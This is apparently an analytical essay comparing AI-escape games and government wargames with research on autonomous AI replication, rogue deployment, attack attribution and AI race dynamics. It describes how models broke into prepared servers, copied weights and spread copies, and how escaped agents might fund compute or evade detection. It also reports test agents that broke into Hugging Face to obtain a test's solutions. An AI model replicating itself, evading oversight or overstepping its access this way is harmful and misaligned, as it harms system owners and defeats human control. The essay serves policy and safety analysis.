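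Only the cheapest A100 makes a profit, and if the AI had to pay a month's rent in advance, it would need more than five months to afford a second one. One good week reported online is weak evidence, and that agent may have run on quite different hardware. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved since then and running costs are falling, so the table probably understates what a good agent could earn now. It is unclear by how much because, as Qu and colleagues point out, no thorough benchmark measures an agent's income and costs together.

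The formula also assumes that the hundredth copy earns as much as the first. A thousand copies of the blogging agent would publish two million posts a week, and each post would be unlikely to still bring in ten cents. Most existing agents that control their own money depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of a novelty cryptocurrency, and that market would fill up even faster. As r falls towards c, growth stops, even if nobody is looking for the AI. The lack of a limit on demand is probably Endgame: Singularity's biggest economic error, and it explains the quadrillions.

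### What the replication tests measured

Autonomous replication means that an AI copies itself to new machines and pays for them without human help. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out a "rogue replication" threat model. According to Air and colleagues, it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI companies were meanwhile giving the subject less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

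RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI introduced in 2025, divides the problem into 20 groups of tasks. They cover getting money and compute, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines and keeping access to them. In one task, the AI has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

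Those models did best at obtaining money and compute, which takes up most of a player's time in Endgame: Singularity. They struggled to install copies and keep them running, which takes a few clicks in the game. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI has to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

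Some of the published scores also allow for repeated attempts. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. A model that succeeds on only 6.7% of independent tries has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Failed tries have no consequences in a test, but an escaped AI that fails identity checks at nine companies before passing one at a tenth has given each of the nine a reason to investigate.

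RepliBench scored the tasks separately. In 2026, Air and colleagues, working with the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested several stages together. They instructed a model to break into a server they had prepared, copy a set of weights and the supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. In a longer demonstration, the same model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine without human intervention.

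The weakness that AISI had found in the later stages quickly disappeared in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but copied the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies.

Anthropic keeps the weights of both models on its own systems, so the researchers had them copy a Qwen model instead of themselves. An escaped AI that couldn't copy its own weights could likewise spread a weaker model to do its work, but it would depend on many agents that might not share its goals. In Endgame: Singularity, by contrast, every new base adds computing power to the same AI.

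The experiment did not cover money, and nobody tried to remove the copies, so it provides no evidence on how well they would survive such attempts. The servers were also easy targets. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defences a company would normally install, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding suitable servers that are open to attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) reports that outside experts see the study more as a preview of AI-powered hacking tools than as an AI breaking loose. That seems right about who would use the capability first, but the capability is still a concern because a tool that spreads without supervision can keep running after its owner has lost interest in it.

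### Growth on stolen machines

An AI that takes over other people's computers doesn't pay rent, so it needs no customers or bank account, and the threat model can largely leave out the economic loop. The growth rate g is then the number of new machines each copy captures per day.

This makes the growth condition much easier to meet. Losses of 3.5% a day halve a population in about 19 days, so the population will grow if it would otherwise double in less time than that. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for each replication and contrast this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. If defenders remove half the copies in ten days, the AI has to double in under ten days to get ahead of them, so each copy would have nearly ten days to make one successful break-in.

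The supply of suitable machines limits how far an AI can grow by taking over other people's servers. Few servers on the internet have the processors and memory to run a capable model. Once the AI has taken the vulnerable ones, growth falls to zero however skilled the AI is, and each owner who repairs the weakness permanently removes a machine from the supply.

Smaller models could greatly increase the supply of hardware that an escaped AI can use. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap household hardware such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with nine billion parameters, tiny by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when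 they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, which is larger, and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought that replicators based on them might follow soon afterwards.

They expect such a population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. By the growth condition, a population that doubles every week still grows if the median detection time is ten days, and the owner of a smart oven is unlikely to notice anything that soon. This is closer than anything researchers had shown before to the opening of Endgame: Singularity, where the AI runs on stolen computer time. But a model small enough for a television box is far less capable than the AI that players of either kind of game imagine, and a slow household connection would make it hard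 for thousands of boxes to work together as one large model.

### Memory, identity checks and free copies

The AI in Endgame: Singularity can combine processing power from any mix of computers. A PC counts as one unit, and better machines count as more.

To run at a useful speed, a real AI model has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so the model needs two of them. An AI that could afford only one would have to switch to a smaller model to run at a useful speed. A month on two H100s costs $3,600 to $5,760 at the prices above, and an escaped AI would have to find that money before it earned anything there. The most capable models may need far more hardware and specialised systems to connect it, which Air and colleagues count among the extra barriers for a rogue AI compared with an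 AI used as a criminal's tool.

Sellers who rent out that hardware may want to know who the customer is. In the game, a single research project solves the problem of identity permanently. In practice, an AI would face new checks at each bank, cloud company and marketplace, and any of them could later suspend its account. Qu and colleagues note that an agent tied to one hosting account can have plenty of money and still stop working when the provider closes that account. If many copies share the account, they all stop together. Identity checks would slow an AI's growth but wouldn't rule it out, because some sellers accept cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank.

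A human partner removes much of this difficulty, since they could pay the first month's rent and pass the checks in return for a share of the profits. Qu and colleagues expect such partnerships to appear before fully independent agents do, because the people who build the agents will want to benefit. The first AI to support itself may therefore have an owner who knows where it is and prefers not to switch it off. Neither the escape games nor Robot Insurgency includes such a character.

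Such a person wouldn't need an escaped AI either. The weights of many strong models are free to download, and a user can cheaply remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. In its 2026 tests of hacking skills, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 also completed Zhou and Freeman's simplified replication test, so anyone with enough hardware can already obtain an AI with that ability.

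In an escape game, there is one AI and everything depends on whether it gets out. Open weights undermine this premise because the number of attempts depends on how many people want to make one. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is excellent against a single escaped AI, but it would still let through about ten of a thousand releases.

### Resources in the wargames

Most of the exercises leave out how an escaped AI would get money and computing power. In Robot Insurgency, the agents have already spread worldwide before the question of how they pay for it comes up, and the AI Futures exercise counts compute as shares of the world's total.

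For an AI that is still inside its developer's data centre, this is a reasonable shortcut. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge. Agents that did this on the company's own processors would have the specialised hardware that a frontier model needs. The company would pay for it, so the agents would not have to earn money or pass an identity check. Their growth would be limited by how much processor time they could use before somebody noticed it was missing.

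The shortcut is harder to defend in Robot Insurgency, whose agents operate everywhere at once and are capable enough to take over factories. Household devices are widespread but could hold only small models, and the servers that could run strong ones are scarce and mostly belong to companies that monitor their electricity and network use. A scenario with agents that are both widespread and highly capable should explain how this is possible, for example by having a few well-equipped sites direct many simple copies elsewhere, because each explanation gives players something different to look for.

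Leaving the resources out also takes options away from the players. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual automated purchases of compute and making it possible to freeze an agent's funds. A group advising the President could recommend either within hours, and could ask the cloud companies which customers had suddenly started renting large numbers of processors. The facilitator would need to add only one page to the briefing, estimating what the agents run on, who owns it and when the next payment is due.

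## How governments establish that an AI is responsible

Attributing an attack takes longer than detecting it. A government can know within minutes that its power grid has been attacked and still not know weeks later who or what did it. Attributing the attack to an AI involves establishing that software was making the decisions, which model it was, whose machines it ran on, and whether anybody told it to attack.

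Escape games skip nearly all of this. In Endgame: Singularity, humans who find a warehouse of 25 computers immediately become more suspicious of the AI. Real investigators would probably first suspect a cryptocurrency miner, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and each wrong guess would give the AI more time. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the players spend the first half of the exercise not knowing who attacked them.

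### An attack without a known attacker

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025 and published the results that October. Seven of the 17 participants from government were current or former principals, and 18 of the 33 analysts were senior. Smith and colleagues invited officials from the intelligence agencies and from the departments of War (the former Department of Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce. They began with offices that worked on AI policy, then added agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect, and finally people who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended by others. Members of a real Principals Committee aren't chosen for their interest in AI, so they might take longer than these participants to consider that an AI had acted on its own.

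In turn 1, the players receive an intelligence assessment that attacks like the one in Los Angeles have occurred around the world, but it does not identify a culprit. The worldwide pattern is some evidence against a state attacker, since a state at war with the United States would have little reason to attack other countries as well, but a careful state might do so to hide its involvement. Smith and colleagues do not say how much weight the players gave this pattern.

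All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible and wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. So they had reason to wait until they knew whom to respond to, but also to act at once because the next attack might be hours away.

### Why the response depends on the culprit

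The players considered an attack by China an act of war, and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. For a terrorist attack, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking the Chinese government for deep cooperation on network security.

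Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually exclusive, but in their examples the real conflict is between the response to China and the other two, which both call for Chinese help. Finding out whether the Chinese government ordered the attack would therefore settle much of the choice, and intelligence agencies might be able to do that before they could identify the culprit.

Responsibility is less clear if a Chinese laboratory or military unit built the agent and then lost control of it. The agent would be Chinese in origin, but nobody in Beijing would have ordered the attack. The players asked for two capabilities that covered this possibility, one for tracing an agent's origin or owner and another for telling an accident from an intentional attack.

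A simple calculation shows how sure the players would need to be. Let p be the probability that China is responsible, with a rogue AI as the only alternative. Say that confronting China wrongly does 100 units of damage, cooperating with China when it is the attacker does 60, and the right choice does none. The expected damage is then

confront: 100 × (1 − p)

cooperate: 60 × p

Cooperating with China and refusing to cooperate are equally good choices when the probability that China is guilty is 62.5%. A committee that is 60% sure of China's guilt should still cooperate, because refusing to cooperate with an innocent China would be a much worse mistake than cooperating with a guilty one.

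The committee could also wait until it is certain. If waiting does 20 units of damage, it is the best choice when p is between about 33% and 80%. If waiting does more than 37.5 units, it is never the best choice, however uncertain the committee is. The figures are invented, and someone who feared China more would choose others, but they show why speed mattered so much to the players. Waiting for a reliable answer can do more damage than acting on a guess. The calculation also treats waiting as equally harmful whoever is responsible, but it does more harm if the culprit is an AI, because a population of agents that doubles every day grows 128-fold in the week between the two turns.

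The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would want whoever was responsible. They identified three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps make waiting less harmful. But isolating a data centre cuts off every hospital or company that depends on it, and the players asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of their emergency measures. Strengthening cyberdefences is slow, and most of the work would have to happen before the crisis.

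### What the players lacked

Some of the capabilities the players requested would be more useful than others while the culprit was still unknown. The last column of this table is a judgement of how useful each would be at that stage, and does not come from RAND.

| Missing capability | Runs in which players raised it | Use before attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and infrastructure | All four | High, if officials know which systems are at risk |
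| Rapid analysis of AI models and attacks | All four | High, since attribution depends on it |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | All four | High |
| Back channel to China about a rogue AI | All four | Uncertain, because China is a suspect |
| Means of counterattack against the agents | All four | Low, because it needs a target |
| Secure communications | One | High |

The players had little idea which machines to switch off. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't have one, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for choosing what to shut down. Companies own most of these systems, and some of the robots would have come from foreign manufacturers, so any targeted shutdown would need their cooperation.

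The players wanted to capture copies of the rogue model and study them quickly. They expected to need help from AI companies, which have most of the expertise, and from the owners of the affected networks, who would hold most of the evidence. They were also unsure how to fight the agents once they knew about them. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area, and such a wide range suggests that nobody had a plan. The agents never communicated, so the players couldn't ask what they wanted, and some players called for research on how to interpret a rogue AI's motives.

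Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and disagreed. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The request for secure communications is the most revealing, because only one group made it. Players in all four runs recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but only that group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use. The same problem would affect the back channel to China, since an AI that controlled the line could alter or invent messages. The other groups' failure to raise this was an oversight in their own reasoning, which RAND could not have written into the scenario.

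### What the script decides in advance

Robot Insurgency stipulates in its script that AI agents have spread worldwide and that investigators proved within a week that the agents were responsible, without explaining how they proved it. The exercise therefore offers no evidence on whether a government could attribute such an attack or whether agents could spread like that.

This weakens the most alarming conclusion. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, citing how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. People briefed that hostile agents are in networks everywhere will naturally doubt that anyone can remove them, so the conclusion largely restates the scenario's premise.

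RAND would answer that the exercise is meant to show what officials would need in a crisis whose form nobody can yet predict. A scripted premise is acceptable for that purpose, just as a fire drill doesn't have to explain how the fire started. This is a good defence of the list of missing capabilities, but it doesn't justify the claim that a response might be nearly impossible, which is about the world rather than what officials need.

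Even the demand for better attribution is partly a product of the design, because players who don't know who attacked them will ask. Players in RAND's other scenarios also asked for ways to get the information the scenario had left out. In the Two Moonshots exercise, which ran six times, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have crossed the threshold already. Those players wanted a way to check technical claims. In the exercises on AI-made biological threats by Shenk and colleagues, where an accidentally released virus causes a pandemic, players gave the highest priority to surveillance and early warning.

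RAND's script could make the players ask who was responsible, but the players themselves chose to reverse their policy towards China depending on the answer. Something similar happened in Two Moonshots, where players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress, while those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with it. In both scenarios, American policy towards a nuclear power depended on a technical judgement that few officials can make for themselves. This finding deserves more weight than the players' views on their chances against the agents.

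To test some of this, Smith and colleagues at RAND proposed running Robot Insurgency again, either with players who could rapidly analyse and attribute the attack or with better-protected infrastructure. If players who could attribute the attack made much the same recommendations as the original groups, attribution would matter less than those groups believed. Girven, who had by then counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, also promised a synthesis of the results. RAND does not appear to have published the synthesis or any results from a rerun by early December 2026. RAND's short web page *Planning and Preparedness* comes closest, giving as a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins. This is surely right, but an exercise was unlikely to contradict it.

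Some of the recommendations make sense even without the threat of a rogue AI. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, also recommends more AI expertise in government, sturdier infrastructure and further wargames.

### How two companies traced the July 2026 break-in

Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026. The nearest real event so far, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models, came a few months later. It was far smaller and killed nobody, but it required the kind of investigation that RAND's script skips.

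Hugging Face knew quite early that it was dealing with AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company did not know which model was involved and considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions. Both were wrong, because the attack came from OpenAI's own tests.

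OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, but staff at first saw no connection. The next day, they examined files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found login credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

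The two companies made the connection four days after the public disclosure and about nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. A government might need longer, because in this case each company held part of the evidence and both were willing to share it. A server name on its own would have proved little, because intruders often route their attacks through other victims' computers.

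Luck also helped, because the alert on 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after the first break-in, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. A developer that had deleted its records or feared prosecution could have delayed attribution indefinitely.

The case also complicates the players' plan to rely on AI companies for analysis. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. A government that depended on a single AI company might find that the company's models blocked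 its requests, or that it was relying on the culprit to lead the investigation. A government would be safer with several partners and at least one capable model that its officials can run themselves.

Attributing the break-in to OpenAI did not settle what kind of act it was. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and had broken in to get them. Nobody at the company had told them to attack anyone. The incident therefore had a known owner, a known model and a fairly clear motive, but no human attacker. The three suspects in RAND's exercise do not easily cover a case in which the agents are out of control and a friendly company is answerable for them.

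### The attacks of autumn 2026

Since then, people have used AI agents to attack organisations in many countries. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase in such attacks since September. The NCSC blamed "threat actors" using software designed for security testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The most prominent tool was Artex, which was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capabilities.

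The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice dated 5 December, helps organisations recognise such an attack. It describes three general signs of an AI agent: the agent decides faster than a person would, quickly alters failed requests, and uses new login details as soon as it finds them. Artex may leave further traces, such as its own name in the label a program uses to identify itself to websites, numbered file names, and new accounts that appear within seconds.

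The title of the FBI's notice is misleading because the notice describes ordinary AI tools, not a superintelligence. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order directs the bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

These signs identify a method and sometimes a tool, but not the attacker. Skinner notes that the FBI named no person or group and announced no arrests. The bureau warns that attackers can change the identifying label and that an internet address used in an attack may later pass to someone harmless. Knowing the tool narrows the search very little. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, Artex appeared as open-source software in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count of its control panels visible online up to late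 November found 8,427, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers.

ThreatRoundup dates the earliest known misuse of Artex to August or before and the FBI's first alert about it to 13 November, about three months later. The FBI may have known more privately, and nobody was under the pressure that 26 deaths in one city would create. Even so, the week that RAND's scenario allows for complete attribution looks optimistic if no owner comes forward.

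### Telling a misused agent from an uncontrolled one

The agencies treat the autumn attacks as the work of people. According to ThreatRoundup, humans still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The agencies are very probably right, since somebody has to install Artex and point it at a victim, and investigators may hold evidence that they have not published. But the signs in the FBI's notice would not reveal an attack that an AI carried out without human direction. OpenAI's agents worked at machine speed in July and used stolen credentials to get further into Hugging Face's systems, so they would have matched at least two of the three general signs. An uncontrolled agent could also download Artex, and its traffic might then look like that of any criminal using it.

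Investigators might also capture the agent's instructions or find messages between the agent and a human operator. A ransom demand suggests that a person is responsible, though an AI that needed to pay for computing power could make one too. The stolen material can also point to a motive. In July the agents collected private archives of cybersecurity tests, which would be an odd thing for an ordinary thief to take but makes sense for a model trying to pass such a test.

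Showing that nobody controls the AI is much harder, because the evidence can look the same whether an operator has hidden well or doesn't exist. A government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to claim that its agent had escaped, and its victim might be unable to disprove this. In some cases, it may be unclear whether anyone is in control. For example, a criminal could release an agent with a vague instruction to make money, check on it for a week and then lose interest while it kept running.

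The rarity of rogue agents adds to the difficulty. If one in every 500 intrusions by AI agents has no human behind it, then 200 of every 100,000 are uncontrolled. A test that recognises 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the rest would find 180 of them, along with 4,990 attacks that people are directing. Only about one flagged case in 29 would be a real rogue agent. These rates are made up, but any test that isn't nearly perfect will have this problem while human misuse is far more common.

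For the first few hours, it may not matter much to the victim whether a person is misusing the AI agent or it is acting outside human control, because the victim has to close the same weaknesses and replace the same passwords either way. The difference matters once a government has to decide how to respond. Arresting an operator, or threatening the state that employs one, can stop a misused agent. If the agent is uncontrolled, there is nobody to arrest or deter, and copies of it can spread while police look for an operator.

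Officials who played turn 1 of Robot Insurgency today would probably first suspect somebody with a copy of Artex and a cheap open-weight model, a kind of suspect that hardly figured in 2025. That guess would nearly always be right, but it would make the rare attack with no human behind it harder to recognise.

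## How a crisis escalates

Once a government has settled on a culprit, it has to decide how forcefully to respond. Games model that decision in two ways. In a threshold model, a fixed response follows when a score reaches a set level. In a choice model, people decide based on what has happened and what they expect the others to do next. Endgame: Singularity uses a threshold, while Intelligence Rising, the exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies, relies mainly on choice. Endgame: Singularity has a single conflict, between the AI and humanity, whereas the conflict in Intelligence Rising is among humans, and nobody plays the AI.

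### Humanity as a single opponent

Humans in Endgame: Singularity have two responses. They remove any site they find, and they destroy the AI once one group's suspicion reaches 100%. Below that level, suspicion affects only the chance that they find more sites. No government disconnects a suspect network, offers the AI a deal or competes with another government for the captured machines.

A fixed threshold lets the player calculate how much provocation is safe. In the 2010 code a discovery adds 10 points, so an AI at 85% with one group can survive one more discovery by that group, but not two in quick succession. In a real crisis, neither the AI nor the humans would know the threshold. Officials who had never faced a rogue AI might not know what they were willing to do until they were asked to decide.

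Organisations have so far responded in smaller steps, as Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute did after the incidents of July 2026. A deadly attack might well produce a response closer to the united one in the game. But when the players of Robot Insurgency faced a deadly attack, their policy towards China still depended on who was to blame.

### Escape games with divided humans

In some newer escape games, different parts of humanity can respond to the AI separately. *ECHO-7*, a browser game by Exodus-Indiedev, features a hidden AI in a world of six regions, each with its own stability and awareness of the AI. The listed features include regional collapse, coalitions and "counter-AI systems", though the developer does not explain what triggers them. Separate awareness scores at least allow one region to fight the AI while another has not noticed it. *Endgame: Singularity* cannot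 represent a country that stays out of the fight, because its four groups are professions and publics rather than places.

In Heart of the Machine, which Arcen Games released in full in March 2026, the player is a newly sentient AI in a city dominated by rival corporations. According to PC Gamer, the corporation that unleashed the AI tolerates it to see what it becomes and whether there is money in it. Those the AI has harmed fight back. If the player steals a company's secrets, for example, that company's security teams attack.

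In *Heart of the Machine*, society as a whole hardly reacts to a disaster. The lead designer, Chris McElligott Park, said in an interview for *Heart of the Machine lets you rule the world (or destroy it)* (Garst, 2025) that the player can blow up a nuclear plant and kill hundreds of thousands of people, and society will just say "We'll look into it." Park wanted the most evil society he could devise, so this reaction is satire, not an estimate of a real one. It still contrasts usefully with *Endgame: Singularity*, where the player loses if a single group becomes alarmed.

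The AI can also exploit human rivalries. The game's Steam description offers alliances with the city's factions, and Gematsu's *Heart of the Machine* warns that seizing a factory for combat robots is "likely to start an arms race". PC Gamer's reviewer could manipulate the humans into World War 4. However, the AI risks little, since Garst reports that the game has no losing condition and that a player who dies in one timeline wakes up in another. Players who start a war "just to see what happens", as PC Gamer's reviewer put it, don't show what an AI with something to lose would do.

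### How Intelligence Rising works

The idea for Intelligence Rising came from a 2017 visit by Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. There he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) dates the game's initial development to 2018. The game had no fixed structure until a five-day workshop in late summer 2019, which is probably why Axios gives 2019 as the start. The team built an online version in 2020 because of the pandemic and resumed in-person play in 2022.

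The standard game has four teams, two for states and two for companies. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, lists them as the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company). Microsoft and Baidu appear in some games. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power for military action, soft power for influence and legislation, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it.

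A round lasts about half an hour and represents two years. Each team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers to basic research or to products. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out all the results together by rolling six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. If an action needs only one success, rolling four dice gives it an 80% chance, so even a well-supported attack can fail.

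A team wins if it leads in one of its powers or in budget by three points for a full turn, or if it safely develops artificial general intelligence or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI systems that together have similar effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team builds radically transformative AI with too little safety.

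Global stability acts as a threshold, much like suspicion in Endgame: Singularity. In an example in the paper, it starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by turn 4. At that rate it would reach zero around turn 6 or 7. Games last four to six rounds, so the players spend the second half close to a disaster they can all see. Unlike in the computer game, four teams move the score. A team that gains cyber power by a hostile act keeps the whole gain, but all four share the loss of stability, so each team can act sensibly in its own interest and still help to end the game for everyone.

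### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The published findings come from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated them. They also helped to design the game and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated. Saeri asked each facilitator to list the patterns they had noticed, then led a session in which they grouped their answers.

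Facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games, but much of the evidence comes from their memories, sometimes years later. The paper gives exact counts for the games and their locations but mostly describes players' behaviour with words such as "often" and "usually". The table uses the same terms, and its last column adds features of the game that might encourage each pattern.

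| What players did | How often, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues | What in the game might encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced one another when research was public | Almost always | Building transformative AI is a way to win |
| States competed by backing companies | Most games | Companies have more research capacity |
| States competed directly, often by nationalising companies | A large minority | States need that research capacity |
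| Teams stole model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events | Teams have cyber power to spend, and can act in secret |
| The runner-up attacked the leader | "Quite a few" games | The game is nearly over |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games | Chips limit research |
| States used nuclear weapons | A few games | The game is nearly over |
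| Parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | Few games, usually with at least one defection | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will defect |
| A team delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety fears | None | Delay forfeits a win |

Companies tended to neglect safety even as they worked to persuade both governments that AI was dangerous. They put most of their researchers on making AI more capable, then rushed to fill the gaps in safety just before deployment. Some tried to get governments to pay for the safety work.

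Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, two systems are both safe 64% of the time and three are all safe 51% of the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that at most one party could win such a race, and that the winner might not be the United States. The games also suggest that nobody may win if too many teams finish together.

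The facilitators worried most about attacks on the side in the lead, and they report growing more afraid of a direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games. The attacker was usually a bloc, such as China with Tencent or the United States with Microsoft. It typically tried to halt the leading side's research or steal the results through a cyberattack, and sometimes used military force. Players in second place felt justified in attacking because, without a treaty protecting their independence, they saw the other side's deployment as a threat to their state's existence.

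Cyber power produced the most sudden reversals. Late in a game, one bloc was surprisingly often ahead in AI research while the other was ahead in hacking, so a single successful theft could wipe out years of advantage. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces. They suggest that this may be because players seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms, and because cyber build-ups can be secret while military build-ups are public. An opponent can respond to a visible build-up before it becomes decisive.

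War never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, interrupted safety work and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly. Less violent disruption didn't stop the race either. When China blockaded Taiwan, American research slowed and trust fell, but everyone kept developing AI.

### Why agreements failed

Some games ended well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate the better endings with coordination between states, a pause before anyone reached transformative AI, and agreements backed by strict verification. They think the best route to such agreements is to recognize the problem early and spend years building trust. Negotiations that began in the last minutes usually failed to satisfy both states.

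Defections can be frequent even when each player is fairly trustworthy. If four parties each have an 80% chance of keeping an agreement, at least one will break it 59% of the time. Adding parties makes a treaty more complete but also more likely to be broken, unless verification improves too. The facilitator made defection harder when the parties put more effort into verification, but few teams gave audits much priority.

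A change of president could also end an agreement. The game holds an American election every two turns, decided by a dice roll adjusted for unrest, the economy and foreign interference. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually disruptive, because the new president's team tended to abandon earlier commitments. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Some of that sensitivity may come from how players portrayed the presidents. According to the paper, even American players were poor at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and their portrayals of Republican presidents varied widely.

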